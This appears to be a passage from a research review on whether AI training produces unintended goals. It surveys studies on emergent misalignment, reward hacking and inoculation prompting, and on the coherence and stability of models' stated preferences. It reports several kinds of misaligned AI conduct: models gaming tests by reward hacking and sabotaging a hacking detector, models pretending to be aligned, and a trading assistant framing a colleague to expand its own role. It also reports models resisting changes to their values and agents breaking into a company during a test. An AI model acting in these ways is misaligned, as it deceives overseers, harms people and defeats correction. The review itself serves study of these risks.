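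Adding good data can also confine misalignment to certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20 per cent that were for fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. On the standard questions, the model gave no misaligned answers. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

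Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had the same result. Even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate was 25 per cent when the model was told to write its answer as a piece of Python text, which resembled the training data. With the same instruction, it was still 22 per cent when only 20 per cent of the training data was insecure code. Some of this conditional misalignment also remained after training on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 good examples.

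These models learned a mixture of the narrow and general solutions. Their misalignment appeared in a narrow range of contexts, but its content was general, since nothing in the fish recipes taught the model to give harmful answers to someone bored on a boat. This fits the maze result that a small share of levels separating two goals can change which one an agent learns. It also means that the preference for the general solution is strongest when nothing in the data separates the two, as in the original insecure-code experiment.

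### Learning to cheat in training

In those experiments, the researchers wrote the bad answers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model can discover bad behaviour on its own through *reward hacking*, earning reward without doing the intended task. For instance, a model asked to write a program can make it exit before the tests run, so no test fails.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack. They gave a pretrained model information about several hacks, through synthetic documents or hints in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to hacking. Once the model had learned to hack, it also behaved worse on evaluations unrelated to passing programming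 tests. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and sometimes pretended to be aligned. When asked to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12 per cent of attempts.

They then changed how the training prompt described hacking. When the prompt said hacking was acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but its broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This technique is called *inoculation prompting*. The tasks and rewards were the same, so the drop came from a few words in the prompt.

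Replications have had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, used four open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. The models learned to hack in most runs, but only some became misaligned, and mainly on certain tests. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant could get its own role expanded by framing a human colleague. One Olmo model framed the colleague in 65 per cent of attempts, and a copy with a different seed did so in 39 per cent. Their results for inoculation prompting were unclear, and the highest rates of misalignment on two of the tests came from models trained with inoculation prompts.

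*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. By the end of training, almost every answer was a hack, and misalignment had risen alongside the hacking. When the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" was added, the model still hacked, but its misalignment score was close to that of models that had never learned to hack. Each condition had four or five runs, which makes the comparison more reliable than most in this area.

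Researchers trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on a wider variety of hackable tasks, where the models had to discover the hacks for themselves, and found essentially no broad misalignment. The models learned many hacks and used some of them in new programming tasks, but they did not become malicious in conversation. Telling them during training that hacking was evil made no difference. Both models did become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on written examples of bad behaviour, so the choice of models alone cannot explain the result.

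The variety of hacks might explain it. Golechha and colleagues suggest that models with only three hacks to learn can memorise them, and that more variety would force models to learn a general tendency to cheat, which would affect more of their behaviour. The experiment with more variety found less misalignment, which counts against this. A model with many hacks to learn may be less likely to form a single idea of itself as a cheater. But the two experiments also differed in how the models learned about the hacks, so neither explanation is well established.

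### Training as the choice of a character

Marks and colleagues explain these results by treating the assistant as a character that the language model simulates. On this view, each training example is evidence about who the assistant is. A malicious or careless assistant is more likely than a good one to secretly write insecure code, so training on such code makes the model more likely to simulate an assistant with those traits.

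Suppose a model initially gives a 2 per cent probability to the assistant being malicious, and a malicious assistant is 100 times as likely as a good one to write a certain piece of flawed code. By Bayes' rule, one such example raises the probability of malice to

(0.02 × 100) / (0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 67 per cent

If the user asked for flawed code, both kinds of assistant are about equally likely to write it, so the ratio is about 1 and the probability stays at about 2 per cent. Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting this way, and the same explanation applies to the educational control.

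Measurements inside models support part of this account. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an internal feature that can push a model towards misalignment when strengthened. In pretraining text, this feature responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found related features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

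The Bayesian calculation cannot be literally right. After thousands of insecure examples, even a ratio of 2 to 1 per example would leave almost no doubt that the assistant was malicious, yet GPT-4o still answered most questions normally. A malicious character need not always misbehave, but Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models behaved differently from models instructed to act evil. The fine-tuned models' answers became less harmful with distance from the insecure-code data, while the instructed models' answers did not consistently do so. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn conditional characters, which appear only in certain contexts. This fits their results but makes the theory harder to test, because some conditional character would fit almost any pattern of answers.

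Jose and Stastny's main experiment was a sharper test. Before reinforcement learning, they trained their model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix vulnerabilities. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged. If this stated view had determined what hacking implied about the assistant, learning to hack should have caused little misalignment. Instead, these models scored 0.37 to 0.55 on misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. Models that learned to hack did adopt certain ethical views when the documents had linked hacking to those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that adding a new association is easier than overriding an old one. So if training does select a character, what a model says about its beliefs is a poor guide to which character that will be.

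Inoculation prompting may also leave bad behaviour tied to the prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models hacked almost every time with an inoculation prompt and hardly at all without it. A developer would want this as long as nothing else brought the behaviour back, but Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts with a similar form could trigger misalignment even if they had the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but did not disappear when models trained on their own answers or on written reasoning, as they do in much reinforcement learning.

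### From harmful answers to goals

If training selects among characters, the likely goals are those that characters in human writing often have, rather than the shortest possible goals or an even draw from all possible ones. For example, when Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. "Maximise hydrogen" may be as short a goal, but far fewer characters have it.

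The paperclip reply is only text, though, not an outcome the model competently brought about. Most evidence on emergent misalignment also consists of single answers to questions. Those answers can be very unstable. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question and found that the average harmfulness of a model's answers could differ by 50 to 75 points out of 100, depending on the tokens. An agent whose aims changed that easily would not have a goal in the behavioural sense.

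Tests in which models take actions come closer to showing that a model wants influence. The trading assistant that framed a colleague did something harmful that would increase its own influence. But the Olmo model that framed the colleague in 65 per cent of attempts acted against a planned monitoring system in only 4 per cent of attempts on another test. A model that consistently wanted influence would have had reason to do both. The trading scenario also supplied the motive and the opportunity, so the model did not need a lasting aim of its own to frame the colleague.

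These models also differ from Carlsmith's schemers, which would behave well in any test they recognised. Most of the misaligned models misbehave openly on simple questions. However, Golechha and colleagues found that telling one such model it was being evaluated reduced its misalignment more than telling it to act ethically did. A schemer would need this sort of sensitivity to evaluation, but the samples were small and the researchers are not confident in the effect.

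Fine-tuning is also a small change to a trained network. Some of these experiments trained only low-rank changes to the weights, and Jose and Stastny's reinforcement learning lasted 24 steps. Such training can strengthen a disposition the model already has, but it is unlikely to build a new one. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model could have aims of its own apart from the character it simulates, and whether longer training would make this more likely. A direct test would take an agent that had been through long reinforcement learning and repeat the comparison of narrow and general solutions with two long-term goals that had earned the same reward. Researchers could measure which goal needs the smaller change to the model, and whether the model returns to that goal with further training after they have forced it to adopt the other.

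## Observations of frontier models

No published study seems to have made that comparison in a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. Researchers have instead questioned existing models repeatedly and checked whether their answers were consistent with each other. A model with a consistent unintended goal should go wrong in a consistent way, while one with only a collection of habits may go wrong differently each time.

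### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask which of these descriptions fits the failures of current models better. One of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had proposed in 2023 that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. To measure this, they borrow a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

*Error-incoherence* is the share of a model's total error (bias² plus variance) that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer to a question is 1, and a model that answers it many times averages 0.7 with a variance of 0.01. Its bias is 0.3, so its bias² is 0.09 and its total error is 0.10. Its error-incoherence is 0.01/0.10 = 0.1, which is low because it gives nearly the same wrong answer each time. Another model whose answers average 0.9 with a variance of 0.09 has the same total error but an error-incoherence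 of 0.9, because its answers vary much more between attempts.

The seed studies compared separate training runs, but Hägele and colleagues gave one trained model the same task at least 30 times. A high score therefore shows that the model answers inconsistently, but not that another training run would have produced a different model.

For programming tasks, the researchers recorded which of a task's automatic tests each attempt passed. If a model passes a test with probability p, bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so the error-incoherence is p. Over many tests, the error-incoherence is roughly the chance that a model that has just failed a test would pass it on a fresh attempt. The same idea applies to multiple-choice questions, with Kullback–Leibler divergences in place of squared distances.

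The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all of which can write out their reasoning before they answer. They did the research in summer 2025, and developers have since released far more capable models. The tasks included fixing real software bugs and answering difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, and safety questions on topics such as self-preservation and accepting changes to the model's training objectives.

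On all these tasks, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Long reasoning might only be a sign of a hard question, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Errors were substantially more incoherent in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked a question about being disconnected, which doesn't look like a settled wish to survive.

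Giving the models a larger reasoning budget had the opposite effect. It raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more room to catch their own mistakes. Averaging several answers also lowers error-incoherence, because it divides the variance by the number of answers without changing the bias. For the erratic model above, averaging nine answers would lower it from 0.9 to 0.5. An agent acting in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

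Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, but this trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an optimizer minimizing a simple loss. As the transformers got larger, they got closer to the minimum, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The team took this as a sign that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

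Future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for, according to a research summary on Anthropic's alignment blog. Its example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. The summary still describes goals that developers train for by mistake as a concern, and argues that research on reward hacking becomes relatively more important.

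### Criticisms of the measure

An online critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's measure, the share of a model's error due to variance, isn't what people normally mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of 99.9 per cent, yet it almost never goes wrong. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores zero. A commenter adds that the best strategy in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, is to choose at random, so a perfect player could look highly incoherent. Someone replying for the researchers accepted that the word had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

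A more serious objection for the question of goals is that a lack of ability is different from a lack of propensity. The smallest transformers in the optimizer experiment missed the minimum because they couldn't follow the path, and nothing suggests that they were optimizing for something else. Similarly, on the benchmarks, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has an error that is all bias, but probably because it has learned something false about chemistry, not because it has a goal of getting chemistry wrong.

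Differences between the questions may also confound the comparison of short and long attempts. Some questions may have only one answer that a short argument can support, while longer arguments can make several answers look plausible. The longer half would then contain more varied errors whichever model was answering. Another commenter thought the link with length was trivial, since harder tasks produce more mistakes. That objection is weaker, because more mistakes don't necessarily mean that a larger share comes from variance. For a single software test, the share from variance equals the pass rate, so it falls as the test gets harder.

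Hägele and colleagues also make a counting argument. They point out that systems that optimise a fixed loss are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems, and infer that nobody should expect AI to become an optimiser without considerable effort. The critique's reply is that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training routinely produces them. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the comparison and says that almost every interesting property takes hard work to instil. But developers do that work when they train agents to finish long tasks, so the rarity of optimisers gives little reason to expect the developers to fail.

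Sohl-Dickstein disagrees with most of the other criticisms. On model size, he thinks two of three kinds of experiment show that more intelligent systems make errors that are more incoherent, and that the third gives mixed results. One of the two is a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of animals, organisations and AI models, which is weak evidence about trained networks. His main, more cautious conclusion is that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent, whereas the link between task length and incoherence is very robust.

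He also thinks that a model with tiny bias and larger variance would be safer. If it pursued a goal it wasn't trained for, that goal would differ between copies and over time, so the copies would be less likely to work towards the same bad outcome. He expects measured trends to predict the errors of very capable systems better than thought experiments do.

He responds to the objection that the study overlooks schemers by arguing that a schemer would consistently bring about an unintended outcome, which counts as bias. This is true once the schemer acts on its goal. But if it answers every test question as well as it can, its only errors are unintentional, and we can't use their variance to predict what it would do later.

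The tasks were unlikely to reveal an unintended goal anyway. The CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level every time, so its error-incoherence would have been very low once researchers moved the coin. While the coin stayed at the end, the agent made no errors to measure. Hägele and colleagues distinguish a model's departures from its training objective from the objective's departures from what its designers wanted. They believe the second kind was negligible in their tasks and expect it to dominate where designers specify the objective badly. So their results are decent evidence that the models of 2025 were unreliable over long stretches of work, but they are little evidence of which goals a more reliable model would have.

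### Whether stated preferences fit together

Asking models what they prefer is a more direct approach. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They made 23 language models choose between pairs of them, then gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², much as Brown and Young scored the objects in their mazes. The predicted probability that a model prefers x to y is

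P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If x leads y by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. If a model chose at random between each pair of outcomes, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, with the model preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60 per cent of the time.

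Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to accept future changes to their values, an attitude a schemer would need, though they were more opposed to gaining power by force.

Preferences also became more alike across models as the models grew. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data causes this. If each model's values were drawn at random from all possible values, we would have no reason to expect models from different developers to agree.

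Later work has questioned how much these choices mean. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of lives in different countries with GPT-4o. The model again favoured some countries when it had to choose, but it answered "no preference" for every pair when given that option. A forced choice can still reveal a real but slight leaning. However, a preference that disappears when the model can decline to choose is unlikely to drive much of its behaviour.

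A fitted scale may also fail to predict choices between new outcomes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from the same list and wrote stronger and weaker versions of each, making 100 sets of seven statements ordered by strength. They compared every version with 30 fixed statements and checked whether a stronger version ever did worse than a weaker one. Someone who prefers saving ten forests to some other outcome, for example, should also prefer saving twenty to that outcome.

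On average, models kept all seven steps in order in 59.5 per cent of cases. The best result was 80.1 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. The models understood the ladders, since they picked the higher step about 97 per cent of the time when they compared two steps directly. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, but size didn't help consistently:

| GPT-5.4 version | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
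| --- | --- | --- |
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because a dip from 50 to 48 per cent at one step counts as a failure. Most of the curves still rose overall, and a curve that never falls closely fitted the average curve. Ajayi and colleagues therefore show that the models' preferences are less orderly than Mazeika and colleagues suggested, but not that they are random. With reasoning on, models kept the order in 89 per cent of cases about life and species but only 39 per cent of cases about personal freedom. The researchers point out that people disagree far more about personal freedom, so the training text may push models towards conflicting preferences.

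Models' preferences also depend on the task they are doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models the same choices with no context and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The order in which the models ranked outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treated one life in one region as equal to four in another, a change of that size would make it equal to nearly ten, or to fewer than two.

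These changes were systematic. In comparisons of countries, for example, all five models' preferences shifted towards the Global South when they wrote video scripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the small Llama-3.1-8B the least, so greater ability didn't make preferences more stable there. Trhlik and colleagues also cite an Anthropic system card (a developer's report on a new model), which found that preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. That test covered one family of models and a narrow scenario about their welfare.

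*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds more support for stable values. Using 150,000 queries based on surveys of human values, it reports a "crystallized value core" in advanced models, but also that no single fixed set of numbers can describe a model's values. This is compatible with the other findings if models share a broad order of preferences and the details depend on context.

### Whether preferences affect what models do

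A stated preference is at most weak evidence of a goal in the behavioural sense. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first measured seven models' preferences over matters such as public policies and lives saved in different countries. The preferences were consistent enough to predict 94.4 per cent of held-out choices.

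The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model valued highly in some cases and little in others. Other language models judged the pieces without seeing which outcome each would fund. Pieces written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance.

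The models could do better work, since pieces written with an added appeal to try hard won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, the piece beat one with no stated cause only 40.5 per cent of the time, even after the researchers removed refusals. The researchers had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the outcomes that changed the models' work were probably ones that training had addressed directly.

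The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, or may have done their usual best on any writing task. Zhou and Ackerman also cite an earlier study in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused. So preferences can affect what a model recommends, but there is little evidence that they act as a general motive across tasks.

### Whether the aims look unrelated to training

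The preferences researchers have measured in models concern human lives, politics, money and the position of AI systems, which are common subjects in human writing. They do not look like Carlsmith's hydrogen goal or the strange goals that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Models that learned from similar text partly share these preferences.

The best-known AI failure of 2026 also seems to be a result of training. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test scored them. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises a score, so an interest in scoring is roughly what we would expect if a model had learned to hack its rewards, and it would be unlikely if the model's goals were drawn uniformly at random from all possible goals.

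The agents' interest in how they are scored is evidence against goals unrelated to training, but not against dangerous goals, since the agents still broke into a real company. It also doesn't rule out a hidden goal, such as one about hydrogen. A schemer with any long-term goal would want to know how its developers score it, so the interest in scoring could be a means to that goal. The simpler explanation is that training rewarded high scores and the agents learned to care about what produces them. The hidden-goal explanation would be more plausible if the agents gave up score for something else when they could do so safely.

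These observations also don't show that training selected the simplest goal. "Find out how the scoring works" and "do what the user asked" are both short in English, but nobody has measured how many parameters either goal takes up in a frontier model, or compared them with other goals that would have earned the same reward.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders rarely see what data a frontier model learned from. When GPT-4o ranks lives in one country above lives in another, the source could be a pattern in web text, the answers that human raters preferred, or a side effect of training on something else. Only a side effect would be much evidence about which solution training finds when several fit the data equally well. A preference that looks unrelated to training may also come from documents that only the developer has seen.

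Each released model comes from a single training run, and a different random seed might have produced a model that gave different answers just as consistently. Agreement between different developers' models is some evidence against this. However, these models learn from overlapping text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's answers, so the models are not independent. Agreement on survey questions also may not extend to the goals of agents that have been through long reinforcement learning.

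A model may behave differently under test than in use, even without deception. Trhlik and colleagues found that the question researchers usually ask, without added context, produced its own distinct set of preferences rather than an average over the contexts they tried. A model that recognised a test and adjusted its answers to pass it would be harder still to assess, and repeating the questions would only measure its test behaviour more precisely. Developers have records of their models' ordinary work, where users are not deliberately testing them, and could search these for outcomes that a model keeps bringing about without being asked.
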